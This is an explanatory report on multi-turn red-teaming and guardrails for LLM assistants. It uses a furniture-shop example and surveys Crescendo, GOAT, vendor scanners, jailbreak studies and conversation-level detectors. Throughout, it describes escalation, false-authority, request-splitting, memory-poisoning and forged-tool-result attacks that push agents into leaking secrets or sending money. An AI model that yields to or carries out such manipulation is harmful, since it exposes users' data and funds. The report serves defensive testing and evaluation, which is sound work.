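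The score that stops the attacker may differ from the score that the report counts as a success. Check Point's attacker stops at 4 by default, although Lakera's *Getting Started with AI Red Teaming* gives 3 as the lowest successful score, so the attacker can continue after a partial success to try for a fuller one. Strands Agents stops its Crescendo attack at 0.7 but counts a final score of 0.3 as a breach. If the shop's assistant only hinted at a special price, the attacker might continue until the turn limit, and the report might still record a success.

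The attacker can also fail, because many models refuse to write attacks. In Owiredu-Ashley's early trials, GPT-4 declined about 85% of such requests. If the tool sent that refusal to the target, the target would answer it harmlessly and appear to have resisted an attack. Strands Agents therefore checks every attacker message before sending it. If the attacker has refused, the tool stops the conversation. It then records the conversation as an error and excludes it from the success rate, unless an earlier turn had already succeeded.

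Owiredu-Ashley trained a model to write attacks without refusing, but it still refused three times in 15 conversations, all against Gemini 3.1 Pro. No attack reached Gemini in those three turns, so its measured resistance is partly due to the attacker's refusals. During development, some trained attackers also drifted from their objectives in long conversations. A test could count ten turns of polite chat as successful resistance, so the shop should read some of the conversations in which the attack failed as well as those in which it succeeded.

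### Families of strategy

Attack strategies fall into a few families according to their purpose. A single conversation can combine several of them.

| Family | Purpose | Example in the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | Make each request only slightly bolder than the last | The conversation moves from permitted discounts to larger ones |
| False context | Make a forbidden request seem part of legitimate work | The attacker poses as a trade buyer with special terms |
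| Emotional or social pressure | Make a refusal seem unkind or unreasonable | Friendly and angry messages alternate |
| Splitting a request | Obtain harmless-looking parts of a forbidden answer | The attacker collects a confidential price list a few items at a time |

The judge needs enough of the conversation to recognise the strategy. Owiredu-Ashley's judges score only the latest reply. This works if the assistant suddenly offers 40% off, but they could miss a price list revealed over six replies. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes a test in which the judge receives the whole conversation, and Strands Agents bases its final verdict on the tool calls as well.

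### From Crescendo to the methods of 2026

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, now a standard method of gradual escalation. Crescendo starts with a harmless question on the general subject, then builds each request on the target's previous reply. The automated version gives the attacker a log of its questions, summaries of the replies, and the judge's scores. It backtracks after a refusal, up to ten times.

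Earlier turns can strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. In a small experiment on Llama 2 70B, researchers used a three-message attack to try to elicit profanity, and estimated compliance from the first word of the answer. The last message worked 99.9% of the time after both earlier messages, but 17.3% of the time without the first. When the last message named the forbidden word instead of referring back to the model's own text, the success rate fell below 1%.

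Crescendo's main judge sometimes marked an attack as a failure because the content was unsafe, even though its explanation showed that the reply met the objective. The researchers added a second judge to check the explanation for this kind of mistake, and a third to detect refusals.

Later in 2024, *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues) gave the attacker more choice. Meta's GOAT provides descriptions and examples of seven techniques, and the attacker can change or combine techniques within its five turns. On each turn, it writes an observation about the last reply, a thought about its progress, a strategy and a new message. The target receives only the message. Because the attacker assesses its own progress, no judge has to run until the conversation is over.

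Methods from 2025 involve more planning. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes two. ActorAttack invents a network of characters connected to the objective and approaches the forbidden subject through them. In X-Teaming, several cooperating agents write an explicit plan, then carry it out turn by turn.

Zhang and colleagues split five multi-turn methods into components to find out which ones mattered. Starting with Crescendo, they replaced one component at a time. The component that writes the next message had the largest effect, while rules for rewriting messages and backtracking had a moderate effect. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest methods under equal conditions, write each message after the latest reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. A method that combined Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's rewriting and control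 rules beat both originals on 19 of 21 models.

Planning many different strategies was less important than it seemed. When run repeatedly with some randomness in its wording, Crescendo eventually did about as well as X-Teaming did with a new strategy for each run, and it reached a high success rate sooner.

Other recent work trains the attacker instead of only giving it instructions. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In each of 50 rounds, the attacker produces 12 attacks for each of four objectives. Training then makes it more likely to produce attacks like those that scored above the average for their objective.

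This makes the judge's errors more harmful, because the attacker learns from them. Liu and colleagues found cases in which their judge credited the attacker with breaking one policy when the target had broken a different one, or none. In the shop's test, a judge might count a rude reply as a success even though the objective was to get a discount, and the attacker would then learn to provoke rudeness. The researchers compared possible replacement judges on stored replies, but did not test whether a better judge would produce a better attacker.

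### What the attack library contributes

A multi-turn test needs less prewritten text from an attack library than a single-shot scan does. The library mainly supplies objectives, opening moves and descriptions of techniques, and the attacker writes the rest of the conversation.

Lakera says that Check Point's scanner bases its attacks on the objective and the application's profile. A customer who adds an objective has to describe what counts as success. For the shop, a good description might be "the assistant states a discount that is not on the approved list", because "gives a discount" would also cover the summer sale.

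*EvoFlint* stores whole strategies in abstract form. An entry might describe how to build trust through a shared profession, and a model then fills in a profession and subject that suit the objective, so one entry can produce many different conversations. The attacker adapts its messages to the replies but follows the stored phases and their instructions for moving from one to the next.

Library scans can include conversations too. Palo Alto Networks' *Scans* lists multi-turn attacks as a category in the attack library and separately describes an agent that writes new attacks during the test. A successful attack from either kind of test can be added to the library, and the entry should include the conversation that led to it as well as the last message.

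### Lasso's four-part scan

Lasso's scan begins with reconnaissance and offers three kinds of attack:

1. **Reconnaissance.** An agent tries to identify the underlying model, the system prompt, any memory or document search, and the connected tools. The findings shape the later attacks.
2. **Static attacks.** The scanner sends payloads from the company's library.
3. **Multi-turn attacks.** One dedicated agent tries to extract secrets and another tests for what Lasso calls competitor drift, which presumably means steering the assistant towards a rival's products. Both agents use techniques that apply pressure over a whole conversation, including a "good cop/bad cop" routine.
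4. **Bespoke attacks.** Agents with specialised roles use the reconnaissance to design attacks for this application. They adapt over several turns and can try to exploit its memory or make it use several tools in sequence.

In the furniture shop, reconnaissance might reveal a refund tool and a database of suppliers' product sheets. A bespoke agent could then test whether text in a product sheet can influence a refund. The two dedicated multi-turn agents would not cover this, because their objectives concern secrets and competitors. Elkaim's shorter scan after a change omits these two agents but still includes some multi-turn testing, because the bespoke agents also hold conversations.

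Lasso can also use inside information that its other software collects, such as the actual system prompt and guardrail settings. This should help it find serious weaknesses faster, but an attack that depends on the exact system prompt is an immediate danger only if an outsider could obtain or guess that prompt. The shop should still repair the weakness, because system prompts often leak.

Elkaim gives no turn limit, success threshold or retry rule for the conversations. A buyer would need these details to compare Lasso's results with another vendor's or with those of a later Lasso scan.

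### Check Point and Palo Alto Networks

Check Point's scanner runs multi-turn attacks by default when a developer starts a scan from code. In Palo Alto Networks' product, a customer has to turn them on for each target, according to the company's *Multi-Turn Conversations*.

| | Check Point | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Built-in, written by the customer, or generated from the application's real instructions and tools | Created by the attacking agent after it asks what the application does, or supplied by the customer |
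| Published turn limit | 10 by default, adjustable from 1 to 30 | None |
| Response to a refusal | Backtracks and tries another approach | Adapts the next attack to the reply |
| Result | A score from 0 to 5 and an explanation for each conversation | A risk score based on how many goals succeeded and how many techniques that took |

Both products accept the application's real system prompt, but the vendors describe different uses for it. Palo Alto uses it to design more advanced attacks. Check Point's judge also uses it to check whether a supposed leak is genuine, because a judge without it could mistake an invented system prompt for the real one.

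#### Resending the history or keeping a session

A multi-turn test works only if the target has access to the earlier turns. Both scanners support two ways of providing them:

| | Resending the history | Keeping a live session |
|---|---|---|
| Where the conversation is stored | In the scanner | In the application |
| What the scanner sends each turn | All earlier messages and replies, plus the new message | The new message and a session ID |
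| Backtracking | The scanner leaves out the refused exchange | The application still has the exchange, so the scanner may have to start a new session |
| What the test can reveal | How the application handles a given conversation | That, and faults in how the application stores conversations |

The shop should test its assistant the way customers use it. If the website keeps a session on its server, a test that resends the history directly to the model would miss a fault that mixes two customers' conversations. It would also give the tester more control than a customer has, because whoever sends the complete history can alter the assistant's earlier replies.

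A mistake in session handling can turn a multi-turn test into a series of single-shot tests without anyone noticing. According to Lakera's *Agent Overview*, Check Point's scanner sends two messages during setup and checks that the application returns the same session ID both times. This check would miss an application that returns the right ID but loses the earlier messages. The tester can check for that by mentioning a colour in one message and asking for it in the next.

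Parallel tests need separate sessions. Palo Alto Networks' scanner creates one stable ID for each conversation, and the company's *n8n and AI Red Teaming Integration* shows how an application can use the ID to keep each conversation's memory separate. If two attacks shared a session, a refusal in one could spoil the other, and nobody could tell which attack had caused a success.

### What a multi-turn test costs

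Suppose the shop tests 100 objectives and every conversation runs for the full ten turns. Each turn needs one call to the attacker, one to the target and one to the judge:

| Test | Calculation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| One message and one verdict per objective | 100 × 2 | 200 |
| Ten turns with three calls each | 100 × 10 × 3 | 3,000 |
| The same, plus a check that the attacker has not declined | 100 × 10 × 4 | 4,000 |
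| Twenty conversations per objective, three calls per turn | 100 × 20 × 10 × 3 | 60,000 |

The last row takes its number of attempts from *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*. The actual number of calls would be lower because successful conversations stop early, but retries and extra judges would add calls.

Later calls also cost more because the history grows. If each message has 100 tokens and each reply has 200, the target processes 14,500 tokens of input over ten turns, compared with 1,000 for ten separate messages. With a live session, the scanner doesn't have to resend the history, but the application usually still has to pass it to the model.

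Multi-turn tests are slow because the turns have to run in order. If each turn needs three calls and each call takes three seconds, a ten-turn conversation takes 90 seconds. At ten conversations at a time, testing 100 objectives takes 15 minutes. Testing them with single messages takes one minute, including the verdicts. *AutoRISE* recommends limiting multi-turn attacks to about 5–10% of the mix because of this delay.

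One way to save money is to try single messages first. The financial-services test mentioned above starts a conversation only if the single-message test has not produced a harmful result. If single messages achieved 20 of the shop's 100 objectives, conversations for the remaining 80 would bring the total to 200 + 80 × 30, or 2,600 calls. Another way is to leave the judge out of the loop, as GOAT does. With one verdict at the end of each ten-turn conversation, 100 objectives would need 2,100 calls.

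Limiting the attacker's exchanges and restarts can also change the result. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods under their original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges per objective, and under a limit of ten exchanges with no restarts. X-Teaming's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 56.6% to 31.8%, while Crescendo's barely changed. A vendor that reports a success rate should therefore also report how many turns, retries and restarts the attacker had.

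### Repeatability

The same multi-turn test can produce a different conversation each time it runs. Models usually generate text partly at random, and one different phrase in an early reply can lead the attacker to a different strategy. Two runs may have little in common by the fifth turn.

Repeated runs show how much of a result is chance. Suppose 30 of the shop's 100 objectives succeed half the time and the other 70 never do. The expected success rate is 15%, but a single run would usually give between 10% and 20%. Five runs would take up to 15,000 calls, and their average would usually fall between 13% and 17%. As with single messages, the tester should report this average separately from the share of objectives that succeeded at least once.

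Fixing the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, removes some of the randomness. A model with the same seed, settings and input should choose the same words, but not every hosted model accepts a seed, and small differences in computation can still change the output. Even if seeds worked perfectly, they would not keep the conversation the same after a repair, because a different reply from the target gives the attacker a different input.

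Stored transcripts are useful even when a conversation cannot be repeated exactly. Palo Alto Networks' *Context-Aware Attack Testing with Multi-Turn Capabilities* promises a complete record of the conversations, and Strands Agents' *Reading the report* describes a record of the exchanges that Crescendo discarded after refusals. Staff can give the same transcript to several judges, so that differences in judging are not mistaken for changes in the application. Zhang and colleagues found that the reported success rate of one method against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when three judges had to agree.

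The shop can also resend the attacker's stored messages after a repair. This takes less compute because it needs no attacker, but the later messages may make no sense if the assistant answers the earlier ones differently. For example, a message that refers to a discount the assistant offered in the old conversation will probably fail if the assistant didn't offer one in the new conversation. So the shop also needs some new conversations with the same objective, in which the attacker can look for a way around the repair.

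## Whether multi-turn tests find what single-shot tests miss

Multi-turn tests usually report much higher attack success rates than single-shot tests of the same models. Companies that sell multi-turn testing conclude that models get worse at refusing as a conversation goes on. Part of the gap may simply come from the number of attempts, since an attacker gets ten chances in a ten-turn conversation and only one in a single-shot test.

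### Human attackers in 2024

The best-known early evidence comes from the data company Scale AI. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced people to attack four hardened models through a chat window. The attackers tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a public test collection. Up to three people attempted each behaviour separately, and each had at most 30 minutes. An attack counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o classified it as successful.

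The researchers also ran six automated single-message attacks on three of the models and counted a behaviour as elicited if any of the six succeeded. The humans' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than this combined rate. On the fourth model, Cygnet, the humans elicited 70.4% of the behaviours, while its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn.

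The study changed several things at once, however. The attackers were people instead of programs, they held conversations instead of sending single messages, and they had a time limit but no message limit. They could also adjust the randomness of the model's answers. But two of the automated attacks used the models' internal weights, which the human attackers could not see. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison, and suggest limiting human attackers to a single message in a future study.

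### Ten messages are ten chances

Suppose a single-shot attack on the furniture shop's assistant succeeds 5% of the time. If the attacker tries ten times in fresh chats, and the tries are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance of at least one success is therefore 40%. In general, an attack with success rate *p* succeeds at least once in *n* independent tries with probability

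1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A multi-turn test that reports a 40% attack success rate over ten messages does not by itself show that the conversation helped, because repeated attempts alone raise the chance that at least one succeeds. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports success rates of 35% for single messages and 86% over five turns, and attributes the increase to gradual steering and feedback from earlier replies. But five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time.

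The formula assumes that every objective is equally easy and that each try is independent of the others. If instead five of the shop's 100 objectives always succeed and the other 95 never do, the success rate is 5% after one try and still 5% after ten. Real applications probably fall somewhere between these cases, so the formula usually overestimates what repetition can achieve. A conversation could therefore succeed less often than the formula predicts and still do better than repetition. To check whether it does, a tester has to send the repeated messages and count the successes.

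Some gaps between single-turn and multi-turn success rates are hard to explain by repeated attempts. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) covers a version of Llama 3 8B hardened with a method called circuit breakers, a model that Li and colleagues had also attacked. In an earlier study, single-turn attacks on it succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo conversations, 20 for each of ten objectives, succeeded 54.2% of the time.

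Reaching that rate would take about 20 independent tries, each with a 3.8% chance of success. A Crescendo attack with ten turns and ten retries could send 20 messages, but repetition would explain the whole gap only if all the objectives were equally easy. The conversations probably helped, but the size of the effect is unknown because the two figures come from different objectives and judges. The researchers also found that their automated judges sometimes counted successes that did not meet their own definition.

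Judge errors also accumulate over a conversation. If a judge wrongly counts 5% of failed replies as successes and scores ten replies per conversation, about 40% of conversations where the attack never succeeded will contain at least one false success. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack can inflate its success rate this way if it stops as soon as its own judge accepts a reply.

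### Cisco's tests of open and closed models

In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (November 2025) tested eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with single prompts and with conversations. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts chosen at random from a private collection. The conversations combined 96 harmful objectives with five strategies and averaged five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, both wrote the attacks and judged the replies. The researchers work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, including the testing platform they used.

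Attacks succeeded 13.11% of the time on average with a single prompt and 64.21% with a conversation. Chang and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' inability to maintain their defences over long exchanges. The table compares each model's conversation rate with the rate the formula gives for five and ten independent single-prompt tries.

| Model | One message | Five tries (calculated) | Ten tries (calculated) | Conversation (measured) |
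|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 71% | 92% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 60% | 84% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 49% | 74% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 63% | 86% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 28% | 48% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 32% | 54% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.4% | 28% | 48% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 56% | 81% | 25.9% |

For most models, extra chances could account for much of the gap. Qwen3 is the clearest exception, with a conversation rate 12 points above the generous estimate for ten tries. But the single prompts and the conversations had different objectives, so even this difference may have another cause.

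Gemma's rate is far below the estimate for five tries. Cisco credits Google's safety work, but Gemma was also by far the smallest model, with a billion parameters, and may have been less able to produce a usable harmful answer at the end of a long exchange. Chang and colleagues propose that future research send each single prompt three or five times. Doing so in this study would have helped to separate these explanations.

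Cisco's next study covered 15 closed models. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks. These are some of the results:

| Model | One message | Multi-turn attack | Ten single tries (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 86% |
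| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | 94% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 98% |

Conley and Chang emphasise that GPT-5.4's rate increased ninefold, but ten independent single messages would produce almost exactly the same increase. They don't give a turn limit or identify the judge, so ten messages may not be the right comparison.

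All three of Amazon's Nova models had lower attack success rates in conversations than with single messages. This is odd, because an attacker in a conversation could start with a single-shot attack that works. The most likely explanation is that the conversational attacker didn't use the prompts that worked best on Nova. The single-message test may also have been unusually hard, because Conley and Chang chose their prompts partly for high success rates.

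The study still gives a good reason to run both kinds of test. Reasoning mode cut Grok's single-message rate by about ten points and its multi-turn rate by about 45, so a company that ran only a single-shot scan would have greatly underestimated the value of reasoning mode. The models also ranked differently on the two tests, and a buyer choosing between Nova 2 Lite and GPT-5.4 would pick a different one depending on which test they used.

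### The same attack in two forms

Comparisons that start from the same attacks show smaller gaps. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) reports that the same attacks worked 21.0% of the time as single prompts and 24.1% of the time as conversations.

These averages are similar, but results differ widely between models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only as conversations, so a single-shot scan would have missed them. Another 8.3% worked only as single prompts. With GPT-3.5, every attack that worked as a conversation also worked as a single prompt, so the multi-turn test found nothing new. A third of the conversations failed where the single prompt succeeded.

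*David vs. Goliath* (2026) compares two versions of an attacker trained to make an agent misuse its tools. One could use up to three turns, and the other had a single message but a larger text allowance. On the hardest tasks, their best success rates were 77.4% and 73.1%, respectively. A single message did nearly as well in this setting, though a conversation longer than three turns might have helped more.

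*MultiBreak* (2026) supports the opposite view. It reports that conversations expose more failures than single prompts with the same harmful intents, and that attacks succeed more often as the number of turns increases. But the researchers grouped the conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed, so the collection seems to favour conversations already known to work. A different program wrote the single prompts, and each got only one attempt.

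### Human attacks replayed on current models

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, September 2026), a payment benchmark, is the most useful comparison on current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It used 4,371 attacks from a public contest in which people tried to make an AI agent at an imaginary bank send money to the wrong recipient. Uchibeke replayed each attack on 14 models, sending either the attacker's last message alone or the whole sequence.

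A program, rather than a judge model, determined success by reading the completed tool calls and checking whether the money had gone to someone outside the approved list. The table covers the three contest levels that had such a list and had nothing between the model and the payment tool to block a transfer.

| Attack type | Last message alone | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Structured text, including forged tool results | 1 of 2,184 | 112 of 2,183 |
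| False claims of authority | 5 of 18,885 | 13 of 17,666 |
| Direct requests for a transfer | 1 of 13,188 | 3 of 12,730 |
| All other types | 3 of 5,067 | 2 of 4,939 |
| Total | 10 of 39,324 | 130 of 37,518 |

The full sequences succeeded about 14 times as often as the last messages alone. Without the first row, the rate only doubles, and both figures are based on very few successes. In almost all the extra successes, the attacker forged a result from the bank's recipient-checking tool. This trick worked against seven of the 14 models. The successes also came from few people, and one contest session produced 67 of the 140 in the table.

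A scan of last messages would have missed this weakness almost entirely. The attacks with forged results succeeded in 111 of 1,441 replays of the full sequence (7.7%), but in only one of 532 replays of the last message. The second figure covers only about 38 of the 103 attacks, presumably those whose last message contained the forged result, so forged results seem to have rarely worked without the earlier messages. However, the last message of an attack can be useless on its own (e.g. "go ahead, then"), and an attacker might do better with a single message written for the purpose.

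The replay may also have underestimated the effectiveness of multi-turn attacks, because the attackers had written their messages in response to the contest's original agent and the replay could not adapt them to a different model's replies. Uchibeke's company develops the payment check that the benchmark was designed to evaluate, but this comparison concerns the models without that check. Uchibeke concludes only that a few similar attacks can account for most of a reported multi-turn advantage, and that testers should therefore publish results by technique.

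### What a fair comparison needs

The shop could compare three kinds of attack on its assistant, using the same 100 objectives:

| Test | Messages per objective | Does the attacker adapt to replies? | Does the assistant have the earlier turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 10, in fresh chats | No | No |
| Rewrites | 10, in fresh chats | Yes | No |
| Conversation | 10, in one chat | Yes | Yes |

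If rewritten messages succeed more often than repeated ones, adapting to the replies helps. If conversations succeed more often than rewritten messages, the history helps, which is the claim behind multi-turn testing. Without the rewrite test, the shop could blame long conversations for successes that came from the attacker adapting to replies. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) uses a similar control, limiting conversations to five turns and giving PAIR, the single-message method described in the previous section, up to five attempts.

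The tester should count every message, including those that backtracking removes from the history. The same judge should apply the same criteria to all three tests and rule on the same number of replies in each, or the longer test will collect more false successes. Zhang and colleagues examined a multi-turn method called Chain of Attack, which had a success rate of 81.1% against GPT-5 with its original settings and judge. With at most ten exchanges, no restarts and three judges who had to agree, the rate was 11.3%. Both rates are for multi-turn attacks, so differences in settings and judging can produce a gap of 70 points even when the form of the attack is the same.

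Multi-turn and single-shot tests need separate comparisons for human and automated attackers. Otherwise, the effect of a skilled person's ideas will look like an advantage of conversation. The shop could let one group of testers hold continuous conversations and give another group the same time and number of messages, but with each message in a new chat. It could then run the automated tests separately.

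Every objective appears in all three tests, so the shop can also check which ones succeed in only one. Suppose 15 succeed only in conversation and five only with rewrites. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The 15 are the ones to examine, whatever the averages are, because a single-shot scan would probably have missed them.

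### Failures that need more than one message

Some failures depend on earlier messages, so a larger library of single prompts will not find them. Purpura and colleagues consider single-turn tests ideal for applications that have no memory and don't use the conversation's history. This suggests using multi-turn tests for applications that carry information from one message to the next.

Topic drift is a gradual move away from the assistant's task or rules. A customer of the furniture shop might ask about wood oil, then about whether it irritates the skin, and end up getting medical advice the assistant would have declined to give at the start. *SafeDialBench* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks that includes changes of topic, reports that models' safety scores stay stable for three or four turns and then fall sharply.

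This is consistent with drift, but the drop could also occur because the harmful request tends to come late in such conversations. To separate the two explanations, a tester could ask the final question in a fresh chat and again after five or ten harmless turns on other subjects. The three-message Crescendo experiment in the previous section is stronger evidence that earlier turns can change an answer, because the last message rarely worked without the first.

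Models can also leak secrets in parts, like the shop's confidential price list in the previous section. In Cisco's 2025 test, attacks that split a request into pieces and combined the answers succeeded 65% of the time on average, ranging from 25.5% on Gemma to 95.0% on Mistral Large 2. This was about as effective as the other four strategies, which averaged 62% to 66%. These figures cover many kinds of harmful objective and do not measure how often models release secrets piece by piece.

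In a test closer to the shop's problem, Conley and Chang report that 31 of 75 multi-turn attempts to extract a prompt succeeded. However, they made only five attempts per model, and there is no matching single-shot result. It is also unclear how many of the successful attempts revealed the prompt gradually. A thorough test would also add up what the assistant has disclosed to one customer across separate chats, since a customer could collect ten prices today and ten more tomorrow.

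Memory poisoning takes at least two separate steps, because an attacker must first get false information into the assistant's memory and the assistant must later use it. For example, a customer might tell a shop's AI assistant that their account has special trade terms, and the assistant might save this as a fact and quote a trade price a week later. If the shop's customers shared a memory, one customer's lie could affect all of them.

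An ordinary multi-turn test can miss this because it ends with the conversation. The tester has to plant the information, close the chat, start a new one and ask an innocent question. Another run without the planted information would show whether the memory caused the result. Cisco's tests and the payment replay each stay within one conversation, so their success rates do not measure this risk.

A series of tool calls can also do harm even when each call is harmless on its own. If the assistant may refund up to $50 without approval, a customer could ask for eight $50 refunds on one $400 bench. Each call is within the limit, so a test that checks calls one at a time would pass them all. The tester has to check the state of the account at the end, including the total refunded.

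In a related failure, forged tool results in Uchibeke's benchmark led the agent to pay because of an earlier step that had never happened. Some levels also limited daily payments, but Uchibeke's counts do not separate single payments that were too large from daily totals that were too high. Conley and Chang say their prompts may under-represent failures involving tools and long tasks, so a low multi-turn failure rate in a chat test is weak evidence that an agent with a refund tool is safe.

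## How guardrails handle an attack spread over several messages

A customer who collects the furniture shop's confidential price list a few items at a time may never send a message that looks like an attack. A guardrail can judge each exchange as it happens or the whole conversation, and Lakera Guard's documented rule is close to the first approach.

### The last-interaction rule

Each call to the Guard API can carry the whole conversation, but the product screens only the most recent exchange, which Lakera calls the last interaction. In the manual's example, a user asks about the weather in London, the model calls a weather tool, the tool returns a temperature, and the model writes an answer. A call at that point screens the tool's response and the answer, but not the question, because Lakera expects an earlier call to have screened it.

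Lakera says the application should learn of a threat while it can still act, before a tool runs or an answer reaches the user. If every call screened the full history, one flagged message would trigger the guardrail again on each later call, and a false alarm might block an innocent customer for the rest of the chat.

The rule works only if the application calls the guardrail at every step. If the shop screened only every second exchange to save money, Lakera Guard would never screen the others, even though they appeared in the history it received. The exception is tool definitions, which Lakera Guard screens every time the application sends them if the policy covers them.

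Some detectors use earlier messages as context. The manual gives the example of the check on whether a tool call fits the user's request, but does not specify whether the prompt-attack detector also uses earlier messages. If that detector does, it might flag the fifth message of an attack because of the first four, even when each message looks harmless on its own. Otherwise, it will let all five through.

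### Catching the result

An attack spread over several messages must still produce a forbidden answer or a harmful action to succeed, and Lakera Guard can screen both. If ten friendly messages lead the shop's assistant to promise a 40% discount, a custom rule on answers can flag the promise regardless of the earlier messages. If they lead it to export customer records, the data-leakage detectors can find the account numbers in the tool call.

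*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tested several detectors, including the open model WildGuard, which judged only the latest message and reply. Its threshold was set so that it stopped 5% of harmless conversations. On two sets of automated attacks against models instructed to be compliant, a harmful answer still reached the user in 13.0% and 3.8% of conversations. On a set based on the human attacks that Li and colleagues collected, this happened in 62.9% of conversations. Screening the latest exchange can therefore stop many multi-turn attacks, but skilled people seem much better than automated attacks at avoiding an exchange that looks harmful by itself.

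It also fails when the harm is spread over several messages, as with the confidential price list. The eight $50 refunds from the previous section would probably pass as well. Dangerous Deviation uses the conversation history, but a refund doesn't fit any of its three types of danger, and the customer has explicitly asked for each refund.

### Why suspicion cannot simply be added up

An obvious remedy is to keep a running total of suspicion. Suppose a detector gives each message a score from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5. An attacker sends five messages that score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35, so none is flagged. If the scores were independent probabilities, the chance that at least one message was part of an attack would be

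1 − (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.65) = 0.72.

This is above the threshold, so the guardrail would catch the attack. But a harmless chat of twenty messages that score 0.05 each gives 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, which is also above the threshold.

| Conversation | Highest score | Average score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in five messages | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Harmless chat of twenty messages | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

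Raising the threshold to 0.7 would separate these two conversations, but the harmless one would cross it at its 24th message. The formula counts every score of 0.05 as new evidence of an attack. If the detector gives almost every ordinary message that score, it is not a reason for suspicion, even when it occurs twenty times.

A guardrail that averages the scores of individual messages can miss an attack spread over several of them. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) points out that an average can never exceed the highest single score, so an attack whose messages all score below the threshold will always pass. Small talk between the suspicious messages lowers the average further.

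Corll proposes a formula that starts with the highest score and adds 0.45 times the share of messages that match any suspicious pattern. It adds another 0.2 if the scores rise over at least three messages in a row, and more for repeated or varied attacks. The guardrail blocks at 0.7. If every message in the invented example matched one pattern, the attack would score 0.35 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 1.00 and the harmless chat 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50, so the guardrail would block only the attack. In Corll's own test on 10,654 conversations, the formula caught 90.8% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations.

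However, Corll built most of those attacks from sentences that already contained typical injection wording. The formula detected none of the attacks in two other collections, in which people or programs escalated in innocuous language. Corll left these collections out of the main results because pattern matching cannot detect a gradual change of subject.

No formula that uses only the scores can solve this problem, because two conversations can have identical scores and different purposes. A hotel buyer might ask the shop for twenty prices in the same words as someone copying the confidential list. A conversation-level detector has to use the text and order of the messages to recognise, for example, that a customer keeps returning to a request the assistant has refused, or that several answers together disclose something the shop would not disclose in a single answer. It must also be trained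 on many long, harmless conversations, so that it does not treat length or a series of follow-up questions as suspicious.

### Products that use the history

OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a check in the company's open guardrails library that uses a judge model to look for requests that escalate over the conversation, among other tactics. The judge receives at most the last ten turns unless the developer raises the limit, and it returns a confidence score from 0 to 1.

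OpenAI tested the check on 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks:

| Judge model | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0% | 1.5 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 3.0 s |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 7.1 s |
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 7.4 s |

The default model detects attacks better than its score of zero suggests. OpenAI's precision figures imply that it catches at least 90% of attacks at a false-positive rate of about 3%. It probably scored zero because it gave its highest confidence to more than 1% of the harmless conversations, so no threshold could bring the false-positive rate down to 1%. GPT-4.1's perfect score may be partly due to its having written the harmless conversations, since *BELLS-O* showed with Mistral's models that a judge may do well partly by recognising a related model's style.

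The library has a separate prompt-injection check that uses the conversation history to judge tool calls, much as Dangerous Deviation does. In a sample test case from OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool*, the user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent also tries to wire 100,000 to someone. The check should flag the transfer.

Parloa, which sells AI agents for customer-service calls, goes further and gives its guard model the whole conversation on every turn. Luque Pérez (2026) explains in *Inside Conversation Defense* that testers got past a payment agent's protections by inserting fake agent replies into their own messages to claim that an identity check had already happened. This resembles the forged tool results in Uchibeke's payment benchmark. Parloa now labels everything the caller says as untrusted and everything the system produces as trusted, and neutralises any text that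 imitates these labels. If a caller claims to have passed a check, the guard can look for a trusted record of it.

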